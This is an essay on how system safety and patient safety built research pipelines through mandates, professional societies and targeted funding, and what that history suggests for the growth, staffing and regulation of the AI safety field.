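# How system safety and patient safety built academic pipelines, and what AI safety can learn

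## Three safety fields and the parts of an academic pipeline

System safety is the engineering discipline of looking for hazards in a whole system, from first design to disposal, before accidents happen. It developed in the 1960s through work on American missiles and military aircraft. Patient safety is the study and prevention of harm caused by health care itself, and it became a field with its own name and agencies around 2000. AI safety is research and practice to prevent harm from AI systems. It is by far the youngest of the three fields. A few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017, and somewhat over a thousand did in 2025.

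People can study accidents for a living only if somebody pays for the research, teaches it, publishes it and judges who does it well. Whoever does these things also steers the research agenda, meaning the questions a field treats as worth funding, publishing and hiring for. System safety and patient safety have existed for decades, long enough to examine which institutional choices shaped their agendas and compare those choices with AI safety's.

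### What a pipeline consists of

An academic pipeline turns newcomers into long-term researchers through teaching, supervised research, paid posts, places to publish and recognition by peers. A student is introduced to the subject in a course, learns to do original work under an experienced researcher, finds a paid post that lets the work continue, and publishes results for other researchers to read and criticise. If those researchers come to respect the work, the former student gains the standing to supervise others, and the process repeats.

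A field can be strong in one part of the pipeline and weak in the next, as AI safety is. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. These fellowships prepare people for a career in AI safety. The estimate is close to twice the number of people who held full-time jobs in the field a year earlier. Even allowing for people who complete more than one fellowship, there are considerably more trainees than jobs.

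People often confuse the terms "discipline", "profession" and "movement" when they describe a field. A discipline is a body of knowledge with university posts. A profession is a group of practitioners whose competence others recognise, usually through a licence, a certificate or membership of a society. A movement is a set of people pressing for change. One person can belong to all three, but success in each depends on different work. A new finding may make an academic's career but do nothing for a practising engineer, whose employer wants a design that passes review.

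The three fields also start from different concepts: system safety from hazards, patient safety from adverse events, and AI safety from alignment. A hazard is a condition in a design or its use that could lead to an accident, and an accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. A fuel line beside a hot surface is a hazard even if the fuel never ignites. An adverse event is an injury to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness. The British definition of 2000 included omissions as well as acts, and psychological as well as physical injury. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. A misaligned system can do damage even if none of its parts is broken.

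Under these definitions, an engineer can look for hazards on a drawing before anything is built, but an adverse event exists only after somebody has been harmed. Patient safety researchers therefore began by counting injuries in old case records.

### System safety: from fly-fix-fly to a military standard

Before the 1940s, aircraft designers dealt with the obvious dangers and found the others by experience. *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, describes how they built an aircraft using the best available knowledge, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, corrected the problem, and flew again. Aviators came to call this fly-fix-fly. It worked best for low, slow aircraft and was poorly suited to nuclear weapons and space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

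Attitudes to blame changed over the same years. Until the Second World War, safety mostly meant urging individuals to be careful. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which looked to aviation for lessons for hospitals, traces the shift to wartime generals who were losing aircraft and pilots in operations at home. They came to see planning for safety as just as important as planning for combat. Several military aviation safety centres followed in the early 1950s. Around the same time, the field began to include human factors, the study of how equipment and tasks fit the people who use them.

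Missiles then made fly-fix-fly untenable, because their accidents were too destructive to keep learning from. Explosions wrecked several Atlas and Titan silos in the early 1960s. The Air Force wrote system safety into the contracts for the next missile, the solid-fuelled Minuteman. In 1969 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, a standard that required contractors to run a system safety programme. This mandate gave companies a reason to hire people who could do safety work.

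System safety had a professional community before it had a standard. According to the International System Safety Society, managers, scientists and engineers who were introducing the method on large aerospace programmes began meeting in the early 1960s. They found that existing professional bodies did not offer "a sufficiently receptive and stimulating environment", so they formed their own. The society's history gives two founding dates, 1962 and 1 December 1963. The later one fits better with its list of presidents, which starts in 1963, and with its California charter of February 1964. Its founder was Roger Lockwood of the University of Southern California, which began advanced programmes in safety management in the mid-1960s, with a heavy emphasis on human factors. By 1969 system safety had a society, a periodical and a presence at a university, all closely linked to aerospace contracts.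 In the 1970s its principles spread to urban rail and the oil industry.

### Patient safety: from scattered studies to national agencies

Doctors have known for millennia that treatment can injure patients, but for most of the twentieth century they did not regard these injuries as a research problem. *The Moment of Patient Safety* (Sirrs, 2024), a history of the British case, quotes an American physician who in 1956 called them "diseases of medical progress". British health officials in the early 1960s doubted that research into hospital falls would teach them much, and their successors thought statistics on clinical error would be of "doubtful value". A London conference in 1968 used the phrase "patient safety" to mean protection from dangers in the building, and its organisers had invited administrators more than clinicians. The phrase became popular only in the mid-1990s.

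Anaesthetists applied some of the techniques of system analysis and human factors during the 1980s, well ahead of the rest of medicine. The other early work was research on malpractice. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, reviewed hospital records in New York State to find out how often care injured patients and how often negligence was the cause. In 1994 Lucian Leape, a physician who had worked on the study, compared the possible death toll from such injuries in the United States to "three jumbo-jet crashes every 2 days", or about 180,000 deaths a year at roughly 330 people a plane.

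The Institute of Medicine, a non-governmental body that advised the US government on health, released *To Err Is Human* in late 1999. Its committee estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, a lower figure than Leape's. It extrapolated from two reviews of case records to all US admissions, using one from Colorado and Utah for the low end of the range and the New York study for the high end. Researchers have disputed the extrapolation ever since, but the estimate drew news coverage that earlier studies had not.

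The committee also proposed a plan for building a field. It wanted Congress to create a Center for Patient Safety that would set national goals, report each year to the President and Congress, write a research agenda and fund centres of excellence. Funding would start at $30 million to $35 million a year and rise to at least $100 million. The committee compared this with the $8.8 billion that preventable adverse events added to health care costs. It called a 50% cut in errors within five years "imperative".

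Much of the case rested on analogy with aviation and occupational health. The risk of dying on a domestic jet flight had fallen from 1 in 2 million in 1967–76 to 1 in 8 million by the 1990s, and the workplace death rate had halved between 1970 and 1996. In both fields the Institute of Medicine found a regulator, a separate research body, steady funding and formal ways of choosing research topics. The occupational health institute, for example, had taken advice from 500 organisations before it settled on 21 priorities. The fall in death rates while these institutions were at work suggests that they helped, but it is weak evidence of cause. The only direct testimony came from the founder of aviation's confidential reporting system, who believed that flying would be less safe without its regulator.

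The committee considered making the centre a free-standing agency, but that would have taken too long and cost too much. It also considered the National Institutes of Health, which already had a very broad agenda and did not routinely study systems of care. It chose the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reasoning that safety belongs within the wider improvement of quality. AHRQ was then the main federal funder of patient safety research for two decades. As a result, the new field developed alongside people who measured the quality of care, and at some distance from both laboratory medicine and engineering.

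Britain acted almost at once. In 2000 an expert committee under the Chief Medical Officer estimated that one in ten patients admitted to National Health Service hospitals, more than 850,000 a year, suffered an adverse event, and that up to half of these events were preventable. The government created a National Patient Safety Agency in 2001 and a national incident reporting system in 2003. Sirrs attributes this response to political and professional pressures as well as research findings. Scandals, above all the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol, had shaken trust in doctors' regulation of themselves, negligence claims were worrying politicians, and managers were gaining authority over clinicians. This account is a useful corrective to the earlier histories, which come mainly from people who took part in the American campaign and give the studies most of the credit.

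### AI safety: from a few dozen people to more than a thousand

AI safety has had no equivalent of the Minuteman missile program and no founding report of comparable weight. It has had field-building, which is deliberate work to enlarge a field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people. 80,000 Hours attribute some of the growth since 2017 to public interest in large language models and much of it to field-building. Their best evidence is a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, in which over 60% of several hundred people named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. Coefficient Giving funds such projects, and its survey reached people who had stayed in the field. The survey is good evidence of how they got there, but it can't show how many would have come anyway.

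The size of the AI safety field is hard to estimate. In 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put the number working directly on existential risk from AI at around 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. It also estimated, with high uncertainty, that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles.

The 2025 figure of just over 1,100 comes from a different method, which adds up estimates of the full-time staff at every organisation known to work on AI safety. The total includes about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It misses university researchers who study the subject outside any listed group, and it probably counts too many staff at some centres with a broad remit. The count also defines AI safety narrowly, as work on catastrophic risk, so it leaves out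 most research on fairness or everyday reliability.

The tally's weakest entries are probably those for the large companies. It gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic roughly 100 people between them. Olson (2026), in a March newspaper column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reports a much higher count, though she complains that it is low. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on the column, the count is about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat objects that the column doesn't define safety work and that it adds together some 200 people at OpenAI and a team of two or three at xAI. Replacing the older company entries with 373 would still raise the total for the whole field to nearly 1,400. It is therefore safe to put the field at over a thousand people, but a more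 exact figure depends on who is counted.

### Which label fits which field

System safety became a profession early and has remained one. The International System Safety Society lists its presidents with their employers, and two of the first four came from the University of Southern California. From 1967 to 2015, none was listed with a university. They came from Boeing, NASA, Northrop, the Navy, Martin Marietta and various consultancies. Universities did teach system safety, but its leading figures worked in industry and government, and it is hard to find evidence of a public campaign in the record.

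Patient safety began as what Sirrs calls a movement, a coalition of scientists, researchers and campaigners who studied and promoted safety in health care. Sirrs dates the academic discipline, with its own theories and tools, to the years after 2000. The word "profession" fits less well because most people who do the work are already doctors, nurses, pharmacists or managers and answer to those professions first.

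AI safety in late 2026 is both a movement and a young research field. 80,000 Hours call it a "nascent academic field", which seems fair because its papers appear at the main machine-learning conferences, but practitioners have no licence or common qualification. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, that political action committees backing AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, while a rival committee that launched with more than $100 million had raised nothing in the previous quarter. System safety engineers never had to build a curriculum during an election campaign. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) sorts the people in the debate into a range of competing factions, and those pictured with the guide include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher,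 and Steve Bannon, a political strategist.

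## Requirements that created safety jobs

Mandates created the paid safety jobs in system safety and, to a smaller extent, in patient safety. A mandate is a binding requirement to do safety work, such as a contract term, a law or an accreditation rule. A campaign can convince people that safety matters without creating any paid jobs.

A mandate creates jobs by requiring organisations to produce something new, such as a safety plan, a list of hazards or a yearly report on errors. A manager hires someone to produce it or assigns the task to existing staff. The new safety officer has rarely studied the subject, so the employer pays for a course, and the officer looks for people doing the same work elsewhere. When this happens in many organisations at once, it supplies students for courses and members for a professional society. Hiring is the weak step in this process, because a manager can meet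 most requirements without creating a post.

### From one missile to three services

The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces the requirement to a specification that the Air Force's ballistic missile organisation published in 1962. The specification covered only ballistic missiles, from first design to installation, and required the contractor to plan its safety work and submit its methods for approval. That autumn the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable, so the company owed the government safety work as well as hardware.

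In September 1963 the Air Force issued MIL-S-38130, which extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems. *The State of the Science of System Safety* (Banas, 1977), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, places this specification in the original Minuteman contract. The thesis probably combines two separate steps, because the handbook's dates put the contract requirement about a year before the specification.

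MIL-STD-882 replaced the Air Force specification on 15 July 1969 and was "mandatory for use" throughout the Department of Defense, including the Army and the Navy. It applied from the first concept studies through production and operation, and required a preliminary hazard analysis of each proposed design at the concept stage. The standard applied to companies through their contracts. Officials wrote it into the request for proposals, bidders included the cost of the work in their bids, and the government paid for it as a customer.

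The cover of the first revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), has "approved for use" where the 1969 text had "mandatory". But *A Guide to DOD System Safety Processes and Organizations* (Hormuth, 1977) explains that department and service regulations still required a safety programme under the standard unless someone gave specific guidance to drop it. A larger change came in the mid-1990s, when the department set out to use fewer military standards. For several years a programme manager generally needed a waiver to put MIL-STD-882 in a contract, until a less prescriptive version appeared in 2000.

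Counts of the jobs these requirements created are hard to find. The Air Force Safety Agency estimates that a very large programme such as the B-1B bomber might have 30 to 40 government and contractor safety staff at its peak. Most programmes needed one or two people in the government office and four or five at the contractor. Hormuth, an Air Force major who had been a safety engineer on an airborne command post, puts the cost at 1–3% of research and development costs on large programmes, 3–5% on intermediate ones and 5–10% on the cheapest. Smaller programmes spend a larger share because many of the analyses are the same whatever the size of the project. Only major programmes had a full-time safety officer. In most programme offices, the safety officer also had another job.

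### The Navy's mandate without a budget

Banas wanted to know why a requirement that looked firm on paper worked unevenly in practice. He interviewed 13 safety staff at five aerospace companies, including three department heads, and 12 safety officials from the armed services. He also gave a questionnaire to 20 Navy commanding and executive officers after lecturing to them on the subject. He promised the interviewees anonymity, and they seem to have spoken frankly.

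The mandate succeeded by one measure, the number of projects that included safety work. The Navy's first contract with a system safety requirement was for the F-14 fighter in 1969, and two more projects followed that year. The Naval Air Systems Command had 20 projects with some safety input in 1972 and 43 in 1976. At the typical staffing rates in the Air Force handbook, 43 projects would employ 200 to 300 people if they all reached peak staffing at the same time. The true number was surely lower, since many of the projects were single pieces of equipment and one engineer could cover several.

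The problem was the budget. A Navy weapon began as a three-page statement of operational need, which was the basis for its spending plan. If the statement left out system safety, so did the plan, and no money was budgeted for it. Banas found that the command had not included system safety in any of these statements. No project had included it in the concept phase either, although MIL-STD-882 required a hazard analysis in that phase. Project managers typically first asked for safety money when preparing the purchase request, long after the budget had closed, so the money had to come out of something else.

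The safety posts were weak as a result. Each of the command's 23 project managers had a charter naming a "Principal for Safety Matters". None of these people had any training for the role, and only one went to the command's safety office for help unprompted. The office was not on the distribution list for new projects and learned of them from rumour, notices and aviation magazines. The Naval Safety Center employed several hundred people, but only one engineer there had "System Safety" in his title. Of the 20 officers who filled in the questionnaire, 17 had heard of the federal workplace safety law and nine had heard of system safety.

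The Air Force worked under the same standard but got different results. At its space and missile organisation, major programmes had a full-time safety representative who wrote the safety parts of the contract, helped to judge the bids and checked that the winner complied. Inexperienced appointees had to take a course, usually four weeks at the University of Southern California. The requirement therefore created jobs, and the jobs created demand for university training. According to Hormuth, the Army recruited safety staff from engineering colleges, trained them and kept them in the field.

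The contractors ranked the Air Force's safety programmes as the most effective, followed by the Army's and then the Navy's. They wanted a separate line for safety in every contract, to give the work a stable place in their companies, and complained that nobody was paying for research to improve the methods. They were safety engineers who stood to gain from more safety work, and Banas, himself licensed in system safety, sympathized with them. But his account of the budget process doesn't depend on their opinions. He advised the Navy to decide whether system safety was useful and to abolish the standard if it was not.

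### Fourteen person-years and a fuel vent

The thesis calculates what a mandated safety job might be worth. The F-14 contract required the manufacturer, Grumman, to search the design for hazards and deliver the results every quarter. Over three and a half years, its safety engineers reported 133 hazards that they rated critical or catastrophic. Banas estimates that the work took 14 person-years, or four people working full time. At $20,000 a year each, doubled to cover overheads, that comes to $560,000, or about $4,200 per hazard.

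One of the 133 was a fuel vent, placed by a designer who had assumed the wrong path for a missile leaving the aircraft. Several weeks before a live firing test, a safety engineer working through the test's steps saw that the missile's exhaust would pass the vent and ignite the fuel. The vent system was reliable, well built and easy to maintain, so the specialists responsible for those qualities had no reason to object to it.

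An F-14 cost about $14 million. Subtracting the cost of finding all 133 hazards leaves a net benefit of $13,440,000. Banas gives $13,540,000, a $100,000 error that doesn't affect his conclusion. By his reckoning, this one discovery had saved enough to pay for every system safety programme the command had ever bought.

The calculation assumes that the aircraft would have been lost and that nobody else would have noticed the vent in the weeks remaining. It also leaves out the cost of fixing the hazards, and Banas chose the case because it was one of the few with a defensible price. Despite these weaknesses, the work would have broken even with a 4% chance of saving one aircraft, before counting the pilot or the other 132 hazards. The Air Force Safety Agency puts the cost of the contractor's safety work on the F-14 at about $5 million over ten years, which is a larger sum but still well below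 the price of one aircraft.

### What hospitals had to do

*To Err Is Human* recommended that regulators and accreditors require safety programmes for which executives would be accountable. The Institute of Medicine had no authority over hospitals, so it could not impose this requirement itself.

The Joint Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations, a private body that inspected hospitals every three years, acted first, introducing new safety standards in July 2001. Accreditation was voluntary in principle, but hospitals relied on it for Medicare certification, state licences, bond ratings and contracts with insurers. The commission's spokeswoman told the trade newsletter Patient Safety Alert, in *JCAHO patient safety standards stress leadership* (2001), that it hoped the standards would encourage staff to report errors and hospitals to deal with high-risk activities before anything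 went wrong.

Trowbridge and Wachter's review from the same year, *Legislation, Accreditation, and Market-Driven and Other Approaches to Improving Patient Safety*, listed what the standards required. A hospital had to run a safety programme with measurable objectives, look for high-risk areas in advance, set up error reporting, investigate the causes of errors, educate its staff and write an annual report. The important requirement for jobs was that an individual or a group lead the programme. A hospital could appoint a full-time patient safety officer or form a committee of people who already had other work. The review compared the proposed officer with the infection control officers hospitals already employed, and found no data yet on whether such posts made patients safer.

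The commission also issued a list of safety goals from 2003 and updated it every year, according to *20 years of patient safety*, a history from the Association of American Medical Colleges. *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, by Donald Berwick and Lucian Leape, the physician from the Harvard study, credited accreditors, hospital associations and professional societies with most of the small changes that had spread through hospitals. For example, hospitals removed concentrated potassium chloride, which kills if a nurse injects it by mistake, from the shelves of nursing units. Of the three groups, only the accreditors could penalize hospitals that refused to make changes.

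Congress instead set up a voluntary reporting system through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act created Patient Safety Organizations, outside bodies overseen by AHRQ, to which hospitals may report adverse events in confidence. It also limited the use of those reports in lawsuits. Each organisation must have qualified staff, including licensed or certified medical professionals, but organisations volunteer for the role, and demand for their services depends on hospitals choosing to take part.

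State law could be more forceful. After Libby Zion, a reporter's daughter, died in a New York hospital, the state limited trainee doctors' working hours and tightened their supervision. Trowbridge and Wachter found three studies of the effect on patients. One found more complications and delayed tests, another found longer stays for patients whose care passed between doctors, and the third found shorter stays and fewer medication errors. Critics objected that the research had focused on hours, although the state's commission had considered supervision more important. Hours are easy to measure, and a rule with a start date lets researchers compare results before and after it. The reviewers also worried that a poor hospital might cut nurses to pay for meeting a limit on hours.

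The best evidence on safety posts comes from England. In 2019 NHS England, which leads the National Health Service (NHS), announced the new role of patient safety specialist. It asked every NHS organisation to name one or more specialists by late 2020, together filling at least one full-time senior post. *Professionalising patient safety?* (Martin, Pralat and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the roughly 800 people who held the title, of whom 184 took part. Of those who answered the question about time, 38% had none officially set aside for the role, and only 16% had at least four-fifths of their working week for it. Twenty respondents were their organisation's only specialist and had a fifth of their time or less for the role.

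Only 23% of specialists took part, so the percentages are rough. Some respondents also said they spent more time on safety than they were formally allocated. Still, naming 800 specialists clearly did not create 800 new jobs. Most respondents (60%) were nurses, midwives or other clinicians who were not doctors, and 72% could reach their organisation's board when they needed to. The plan included advanced training in safety science for all specialists, so the request created demand for teaching even where it did not free anyone's time.

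### Do mandates mostly produce paperwork?

Considerable evidence supports the sceptical view that mandates produce documents more than safety. The glossary in the Air Force handbook names two kinds of bad contract writing, which suggests that both were common. "Boilerplate" means safety requirements copied from old contracts whether or not they apply, and "smorgasbord" means every part of MIL-STD-882 included without a reason. The contractors in Banas said that the government demanded too much safety data. They also said that the accident data it supplied was late and thin, and one called the services' safety centres "a statistical graveyard".

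In health care, too, one of the people whom Martin and colleagues interviewed about the English role described an old habit of believing that a completed audit and committee minutes put a manager "in the clear". Mark Chassin, then head of the Joint Commission, and his colleague Jerod Loeb thought government regulation was unlikely to make hospitals highly reliable, and they wanted to remove mandates that distracted from quality, according to Relias Media's *Specific patient safety steps urged for hospitals*. The Joint Commission is a private accreditor, so it has an interest in preferring its own methods to the government's, but it also knows better than most how hospitals behave under inspection.

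Yet the project managers learned about the F-14's fuel vent through paperwork too, from one entry in a quarterly delivery that the contract required. The entry was useful because a skilled person had written it and the people who received it could change the aircraft. Members of the Air Force's safety working groups had to have the authority to make engineering decisions at the meeting, and many did their own analyses. The Navy's groups relied on the same few safety specialists, who advised but did not routinely do analyses. Contractors thought the Navy had too few people even to judge the safety section of a bid.

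The sceptics are therefore right about a mandate that falls only on the organisation producing the documents. Such a mandate also needs jobs at the organisation receiving them, for people who can read a hazard analysis and act on it. Banas gives no accident rates by service to show how much this mattered, so the conclusion rests on how the groups worked and what contractors thought of them.

### What binds AI developers in late 2026

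The European Union's AI Act has the broadest binding duties. They apply to companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU. A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. A company can do much of this work with its own staff. The accompanying code of practice asks for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but signing the code is voluntary and Meta declined.

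California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

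The federal position is less clear. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate with government testers, but a programme that rests on an executive order and pressure can disappear with the next administration, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a career or opening a university course.

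Most of the work under these rules falls to the developers' own employees, who will usually write the framework, run the tests and file the incident reports. Grumman's safety engineers also worked inside the company. None of the rules sets a minimum number of safety staff. Outside the companies, the jobs most likely to last are public ones at the European Commission's AI Office and New York's new office, because a statute gives those offices continuing work. Jobs for independent evaluators are less likely to last, because demand for them comes from a voluntary code and from companies that want something to disclose.

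Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stronger duties in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would let the government block risky training, and it would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The risk assessments would mostly add staff at the developers, while outside testing would create work for independent organisations. To use its power to block training, the government would need officials who could judge which training was risky.

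Evaluators inside AI laboratories have a close precedent in system safety. The armed services kept offices in their contractors' factories, and each office named a government safety representative for every programme in the plant. Hormuth thought this allowed far more frequent checks than visits from a distant programme office. The Navy's experience shows why it matters who pays safety staff. Its safety centre often ran out of travel money, and several projects paid for the centre's staff to attend the projects' safety meetings. Banas wanted the Navy to fund safety staff independently of the projects they examined. A law on outside testing of AI would also have to settle who pays the evaluators, because those who depend on a developer for their next contract could lose it if the developer dislikes their results.

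## Research money and who chose the questions

A contract for a hazard analysis pays for answers about one aircraft, not for research into whether hazard analysis works or how to improve it. Research funding can pay for that work, and it reaches researchers in two main ways. With investigator-led funding, researchers propose their own questions and the funder asks other researchers to judge the proposals. With a targeted call, the funder picks the topic, sets the conditions and budget, and invites researchers to compete for the money.

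AHRQ offered both, and described the terms in a December 2003 report to the Senate. A researcher with a question about patient safety could apply for up to $100,000 a year for two years to try out a method, or up to $500,000 a year to run a full-scale study. The targeted calls had their own topics and rules. AHRQ also gave some money for practice alone. In 2003 it offered $3 million to health care institutions to assess their risks or adopt proven safety practices, provided they paid at least half the cost. It received 117 applications, more than for any earlier call, and made 13 awards.

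If most research money is investigator-led, researchers in a field study what they already know how to study. A targeted call can draw people to a neglected topic within a year, but if the funder chooses badly, many researchers will spend years on the wrong question. Money for practice may help patients or passengers directly, but it adds little general knowledge unless someone also pays to measure the results.

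### System safety had customers but few research funders

Almost all the early money in system safety went to practice. The armed services bought analyses of particular weapons but, as Banas's contractors complained, no research into better methods. New methods appeared as by-products of contracts. While studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The Air Force wanted to know whether a missile could launch by mistake, but it had much less reason to pay for a comparison of fault trees with other methods.

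The first large research budget came from nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. The Reactor Safety Study, which cost about $4 million and appeared in 1975, combined fault trees with event trees, which follow an initial failure forwards to its possible outcomes. The government, which had to defend reactors to a worried public, chose the question, and answering it required numbers. After operators' mistakes contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put more money into estimating how often people make errors at a control panel.

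NASA became another important funder. Its researchers studied how airline crews communicate and make decisions, and from 1976 it ran aviation's confidential reporting system with money from the Federal Aviation Administration. In 1997, after a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by 80% in ten years, NASA promised about $500 million over five years for aviation safety research. That was about $100 million a year, twice what AHRQ had for patient safety in 2001.

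These programmes filled much of the gap that the contractors had complained about, but each agency paid for research on accidents in its own industry. System safety engineers could borrow the results. It is hard to find a funder whose main job was to improve system safety methods across industries, or to test whether the analyses required by MIL-STD-882 prevented accidents.

### How AHRQ turned $50 million into research questions

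Patient safety had its own funder almost from the start. Before 2000, AHRQ supported a few good studies that researchers had proposed themselves. *A Strategic Approach for Funding Research* (2005), a history of the programme published by the agency, calls this approach "more opportunistic than strategic". The agency had been preparing a targeted call for proposals since early 1999 and issued it within weeks of *To Err Is Human*. It funded six projects, including one on teamwork in neonatal intensive care and another on computerised prescribing for outpatients.

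Congress then raised the agency's patient safety budget from $20 million to $50 million for 2001. The budget rose to $55 million in 2002 and $60 million in 2003, making AHRQ the world's largest sponsor of patient safety research. The programme began with more money than the Institute of Medicine had recommended, but its funding grew more slowly than the institute's committee wanted.

AHRQ and other federal agencies held a one-day national summit in Washington in September 2000 to decide what to study. They mostly asked people who would use the research, rather than those who would do it, what they needed to know. Witnesses gave written and oral testimony, which the organisers condensed into 11 questions. The first was about what causes medical errors, and two were about systems for reporting them. Others covered human factors, technology, working conditions, training, leadership and the spread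 of proven practices.

AHRQ issued six targeted calls over the next six months. Together they produced 76 awards.

| Call | Awards | What the researchers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | 21 | Measure how staffing, workload, fatigue and the workplace affect safety |
| Developing centres | 19 | Plan for a year, then run at least one pilot study |
| Error reporting | 16 | Test voluntary and mandatory systems for reporting errors |
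| Clinical informatics | 11 | Test tools such as handheld decision aids and surgical simulators |
| Dissemination and education | 6 | Try new ways of teaching clinicians about safety |
| Centres of excellence | 3 | Keep at least three projects running for five years |

Congress was strongly interested in error reporting and required AHRQ to spend almost half of the 2001 money on it. The reporting call therefore had a budget of $25 million, which funded about a fifth of all the awards. If AHRQ had divided the money in proportion to the summit's list, reporting would have received less than a fifth of it. Researchers compared state systems, telephone hotlines, web forms and malpractice insurers' records, and some studied how hospitals tell patients and families about an error.

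The emphasis on reporting had a drawback, because a reporting system contains only the events that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. That makes it a poor way to measure how often patients are harmed. In their early results, the grantees found that no single source of data was enough to understand the errors that injure patients. They also concluded that reporting would not work well unless the law protected the reports. Congress provided that protection in the 2005 act, so the money it had steered towards reporting did at least help with a question it had to answer.

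The call on working conditions is the best argument for targeted funding. Health care had little direct evidence that tired or overstretched nurses make more mistakes, though many people assumed it, and the existing studies conflicted. No drug company had an obvious reason to pay for better ones. AHRQ held two conferences on the subject, in 1999 and 2000, and used them to write the call, which led to studies of nurse fatigue, long shifts in intensive care, and home care. Without it, years might have passed before enough investigators proposed the topic on their own.

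AHRQ could choose research questions faster than it could find people to answer them. It planned to fund up to five centres of excellence with experienced teams from several disciplines, but funded only three because the field was "insufficiently developed". It moved the rest of the money to other parts of the programme, including the 19 developing centres. These groups had done some work on safety but lacked staff or partners, and their three-year grants began with a year of planning. By the end of 2003, members of three of the groups had won further research grants, an early sign that the approach worked, though AHRQ itself had awarded some of those grants.

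AHRQ also struggled to keep up with its own programme. The number of grants rose sharply but the number of staff managing them did not, so the agency paid an outside coordinating centre to help with meetings, advice to grantees and progress reports.

A review of the first projects found that 27 aimed mainly to assess ways of preventing errors, and only five to measure how often errors happen and to whom. This suited Congress and the public, who wanted quick results, but it left the field without good baselines, which later made it harder to tell whether care had become safer. The review found the largest gaps in research on why hospitals do or don't adopt safe practices, how staff pass on information when patients move between places of care, and what effect organisational culture has.

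The next big sum went mostly to health information technology, for which AHRQ's 2004 budget set aside $50 million, as much as the whole safety programme had received in 2001. Some of it addressed the gaps by supporting the sharing of records between hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. But the technology was chosen first, and researchers interested in communication or culture had a better chance of funding if their project included an electronic record.

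### The collapse of AHRQ's grants in 2025–26

The House of Representatives' spending bill for fiscal 2016 would have closed AHRQ, according to Health Data Management's *Congress Cuts AHRQ FY16 Budget, But Agency Survives*. After lobbying by researchers, Congress instead cut the agency's budget by about 8%, from $364 million to $334 million. In 2025 and 2026 Congress continued to fund the agency, but the executive branch largely stopped spending the money.

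AHRQ lost staff first. It had about 300 employees in early 2025. Roughly half resigned after a warning from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and the health department fired another 111 on 1 April, according to Healthbeat's *What's lost* (2025). Those figures would leave only about 40 people, so some departures probably overlapped or took effect later. Official data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* show 103 employees in December 2025. By late July 2026 there were 74, according to AJMC's *AHRQ Grant Freeze Halts Patient Safety Research Nationwide* (2026).

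*What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations, reports that nearly all the agency's staff who managed outside grants lost their jobs in April 2025, and that the panels that judged applications stopped meeting. Without these people, the agency could not process new applications or monitor the work it was already funding. As a result, new awards fell from 393 in fiscal 2024 to seven in 2025 and none in 2026, according to Boyle (2026), a letter to the administration from the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee.

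Congress appropriated $345 million for AHRQ in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Accounts of how much the agency spent differ partly because they come from different months:

- In April 2026, Roll Call's *‘Nobody answers’* reported that AHRQ had spent none of it. FABBS, also in April, put spending in early March at less than 1% of the money for outside grants.
- By 29 July, AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants, according to a review of federal records in Allen (2026), in *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*.
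- In August, AHRQ had awarded less than 10% of the $214.1 million that Congress had intended for research on costs, quality and outcomes, according to Cope (2026), in *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards*.

The last two agree. Fifteen million dollars is about 4% of the full appropriation and 7% of the part meant for research.

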